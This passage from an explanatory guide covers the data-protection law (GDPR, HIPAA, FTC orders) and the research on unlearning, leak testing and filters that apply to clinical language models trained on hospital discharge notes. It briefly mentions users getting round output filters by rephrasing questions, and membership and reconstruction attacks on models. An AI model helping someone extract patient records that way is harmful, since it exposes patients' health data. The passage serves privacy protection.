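Sending the weights to C in Ohio is a transfer out of the EU, so the hospitals need standard contractual clauses or another approved mechanism. They can't sign clauses with everyone who downloads a published file, and they would struggle to find an Article 9 exception for making discharge notes public. Publication also makes later erasure almost impossible. Article 19 generally requires a controller to tell each recipient about an erasure, but the hospitals wouldn't know who had the file. They should deal with Keller and D before publishing.

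### Three scenarios for a model trained unlawfully

D is a public hospital that relied on legitimate interest, which public authorities can't use as a legal basis when performing their tasks. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 covers this kind of mistake, training without a valid Article 6 basis, but not other breaches, such as failing to inform patients.

A regulator can fine the controller, temporarily restrict the processing or order the controller to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. It can order erasure even if no patient has complained. It may consider the risk to patients, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Since D's notes are easy to separate from the other 36,000,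 an order to retrain without them seems more likely than an order to destroy the model.

What happens to the model after that depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

**The same controller keeps the model.** If the regulator orders the hospitals to delete D's data, they can't keep using those data in the model. Otherwise, the regulator decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects later use, and whether training and use had separate purposes. If the hospitals rely on legitimate interest to run the model, D's mistake counts against them in the balancing test, partly because D's patients may not expect the use.

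**Another controller deploys it.** Suppose a clinic in Austria buys the model. The clinic is responsible for its own processing, and the regulator will ask whether it made an appropriate check that the model was developed lawfully. The EDPB expects the clinic to look at the source of the data, including whether they came from a breach, and at whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The higher the risk to the patients in the training data, the more thorough the check should be. For a model that can repeat discharge notes, the clinic should probably ask for each hospital's legal basis and the results of the leak tests, which would have exposed D's mistake.

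The clinic can't rely on the developer's paperwork alone. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB says this declaration may not be conclusive. If the clinic relies on legitimate interest, the regulator also considers how serious the original breach was and whether the model has filters that the clinic can't bypass.

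**The hospitals make the model anonymous first.** If they can show that running the model no longer involves personal data from training, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and D's mistake doesn't make later use unlawful. The GDPR does cover the details doctors type in about new patients. The regulator can still punish the unlawful training and order corrective measures.

National law can be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

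### Retraining, unlearning and filters

Of the usual remedies, only retraining from scratch without Keller's note and D's 4,000 removes their influence completely. Retraining requires the other patients' notes, so hospitals that deleted the training data to comply with the storage rules would have to assemble them again. They could retrain less often by handling erasure requests in monthly batches, which would take 36 days of training a year in the example above.

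Even retraining can create a risk for patients whose records remain in the dataset. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a few records and requests their deletion. For certain tasks, the attacker can reconstruct almost all the other records from how the results change, even though the same tasks would be secure without deletions. The result is theoretical and covers only particular tasks, but it is a reason not to publish new weights after every deletion request.

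#### Tests of unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to give the same result as retraining with less computation. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model does worse on the notes being removed. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) warns that approximate methods often have no formal guarantee that the data are gone, so developers have to test them with strong attacks.

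In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of making trained models forget patient records, using models that predict diagnoses from hospital notes. In one test, they removed the influence of 128 of 30,257 records from a model with an F1 score of 0.60. This score combines the share of diagnoses found with the share of predictions that are right. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.06. SCRUB, the best method, left it at 0.62, compared with 0.58 for a model retrained without the records.

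The evidence that SCRUB removed the records is much weaker. It comes from a membership attack scored from 0, for no detectable trace, to 1. The original model scored only 0.04 before any records were removed, so the attack could barely detect records that the model had been trained on. The SCRUB model also predicted the diagnoses in the "forgotten" records better than the retrained model did, scoring 0.65 against 0.60.

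Language models that answer questions about patients seem harder to fix. *AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 8,820 published patient notes and tried to make it forget a random 5% to 25% of the patients. Two of the four methods left the model useful but still able to answer most questions about the patients it should have forgotten. A third made the model useless, and it began repeating the same token. The fourth kept the model useful when there were few patients to forget but made it useless when there were many. Questions the model had never seen could also bring back facts from supposedly forgotten notes.

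Unlearning can also harm the patients who remain. When Davoudi and colleagues made the model forget only cancer patients, two methods reduced its score on the remaining cancer patients from about 0.83 to 0.37 as the number forgotten grew. The largest test was extreme, removing 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients. Even the smallest removed 441, so the study doesn't show what would happen if only Keller left.

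The tests in *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) are closer to D's departure. They compared 12 methods for removing a hospital, a diagnosis or some patients from a distributed model of medical images. Chen and Shu created most of the "hospitals" by dividing up existing datasets. For many tasks, removing one hospital barely changed the model's performance, so good performance didn't show whether the hospital's data were gone. In one test, a model that outlined polyps scored 0.648 after gradient ascent and 0.647 after retraining, but a membership attack on the gradient ascent model scored 0.77, where 0.5 is ideal. Another method, FedEraser, reduced the attack's score to 0.51 on that dataset but only to 0.65 on another set of polyp images.

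Hospitals may also be unable to check the result themselves. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes this as a gap in the approximate methods. It mentions a protocol that lets a departing hospital test the new model with its hardest and most unusual records, which are often the most exposed.

On this evidence, the group shouldn't tell Keller or a regulator that unlearning has erased her data unless it has tested that particular model with an attack that was able to detect her note in the model before the deletion.

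#### Output filters

A filter can stop the model from showing Keller's name or diagnosis, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, say that users may get around filters by repeating or adapting their questions. Filters also have to detect patient information. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), an automated detection tool missed 30 pieces of PHI in 10,000 responses from a fine-tuned model. Most were only a patient's sex, but some were dates, ages or locations.

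Filters are still useful on a query service while the hospitals prepare to retrain, but they can't protect published weights, because anyone who downloads the file can run the model without them.

### Can weights be PHI?

Under HIPAA, the answer depends on the definition of individually identifiable health information. The hospitals can apply it to the weights in four steps:

1. **Who created or received the information?** IntuitionLabs' *What Counts as PHI When Using AI?* (2026) explains that PHI is information that a covered entity or business associate creates, receives, maintains or transmits. Weights that C or its vendor trains meet this condition.
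2. **Does its form matter?** HIPAA covers information in any form or medium, so storing a note as numbers doesn't exclude it.
3. **Does it relate to one person's health, care or payment?** A weight that summarises thousands of patients doesn't. A set of weights that can reproduce one patient's discharge note arguably does.
4. **Does it identify the person, or is there a reasonable basis to believe that somebody could use it to identify her?** A model that repeats a name and diagnosis seems to meet this condition. If it repeats only "wound infection on day 12", the answer depends on what else somebody could find out.

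By this reasoning, the small infection model from the earlier examples isn't PHI, but the ten hospitals' language model probably is, at least if the notes contained names. HHS does not appear to have said whether weights can be PHI, and no court seems to have settled the question.

Training on de-identified notes weakens the argument that a model is PHI but doesn't eliminate it. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could cast doubt on whether the hospital still meets Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition, but they describe the law as uncertain.

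If the weights are PHI, publishing them would in practice require every patient's authorisation, and selling them could break the ban on selling PHI. But HIPAA has no general right to erasure, and a patient who revoked an authorisation couldn't oblige C to undo earlier training.

### When the contract ends or the model leaks

When C's contract with the vendor ends, the vendor must return or destroy all PHI it holds for C, in any form, if feasible. If it isn't, the vendor must keep protecting the PHI and use it only for purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. If the weights are PHI, the vendor might argue that it can't remove C's part without destroying a model that nine other hospitals still use. That might justify keeping the model running for those nine, but not selling it to new customers.

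A leak could also trigger a duty to notify patients. In an example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a doctor writing one patient's discharge note accepts a suggested line containing another patient's name and appointment. If the first patient reads the note, the hospital has disclosed the other patient's PHI to her. HIPAA presumes that an unpermitted disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the PHI has been compromised. The hospital must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Under the GDPR, a controller normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach, and must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high.

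These rules are hard to apply to published weights, because the hospitals may know that the weights can leak patients' notes without knowing whose. They would have to test the model for each patient's notes or warn all 40,000 patients.

A company outside HIPAA, such as the maker of a health app, may have to follow the Health Breach Notification Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2026 the FTC withdrew its 2021 policy statement on breaches by such apps because later rulemaking had superseded it, according to its *Rescission of Policy Statement*. The rule itself still applies.

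A contract can settle much of this in advance. Morgan Lewis advises healthcare organisations to define data ownership, retention and reuse in their contracts. It also advises them to avoid or limit training on PHI unless the model stays in a closed environment built by or for the covered entity. The ten hospitals should also agree:

- whether they will treat the weights as PHI and personal data, whatever a regulator later decides
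- who may keep, sell or publish a copy
- who pays for retraining when a patient or hospital leaves
- who tests the model for leaks, and whom they must tell about the results

These terms bind only the parties. They can't take away Keller's right to erasure or stop a regulator from ordering the hospitals to delete the model.

### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC has ordered companies to give up models built on wrongly obtained data, whether or not the weights reveal anyone's data. It first did so in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to Mintz (2024), that order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from Facebook users' data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with the photo app company Everalbum used similar words for face recognition models, which the company had to delete within 90 days and confirm in a sworn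 statement that it had done so. CyberScoop reports that later cases included one involving a diet app for children.

Under an order with that wording, D's 4,000 notes would be enough to require deleting the whole model. The EDPB's approach is more lenient towards the hospitals, since a regulator can consider retraining before it orders deletion. The FTC's main consumer protection powers don't cover most non-profit hospitals, so an FTC order would more likely be against the vendor.

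The FTC can still order such deletions but has become reluctant to do so. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that they "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained on the table (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion, although OkCupid had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai to train face recognition models.

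Clarifai deleted the three million photos and the models anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and had no power to fine anyone for the violations in the case. If the agency cannot impose fines and gives up deletion, it can do little more than order a company not to mislead people again.

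The White House has also told the FTC to review past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order had banned a product that generated customer reviews and didn't concern unlawfully obtained training data, so setting it aside doesn't show that the FTC would now reverse the Everalbum order.

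### Where the architecture matters

The ten hospitals could have trained the same model on a central server or by distributed training. The choice affects how they handle the records much more than what they are allowed to do with the finished weights.

| Step | Pooled project | Distributed project |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Keller's training record | A and whoever runs the pool delete their copies | A deletes its own copy |
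| Answer her access request | The operator can search the pool and test the model | A searches its records and tests the model |
| Retrain without her or D | One server repeats the training, if the pool still exists | The remaining hospitals repeat every round together |
| Check that D's data are gone | One team can run the test | D has to run the test or share its records |
| Send data to Ohio | Records, if the server is there, and later the weights | Updates and weights in every round |
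| End the vendor's contract | The vendor returns or destroys the records, and the weights if they are PHI | The vendor does the same with any updates and weights that are PHI |
| Respond to a break-in | A thief may have all 40,000 patients' notes | A thief at one hospital has that hospital's notes, and perhaps the weights |
| Use, sell or publish the weights | Each use needs a basis if the weights are personal data | The same |
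| Obey an order to delete the model | Everyone with a copy deletes it | The same |

In distributed training, secure aggregation also conflicts with some unlearning methods. Methods such as FedEraser adjust the updates that each hospital sent during training, so the coordinator has to store those updates, but secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing them. Hospitals that use secure aggregation to protect patients during training therefore can't use these methods when D leaves. Storing the updates instead creates another set of files that may be personal data, and A would have to consider those files too when Keller asks for erasure.
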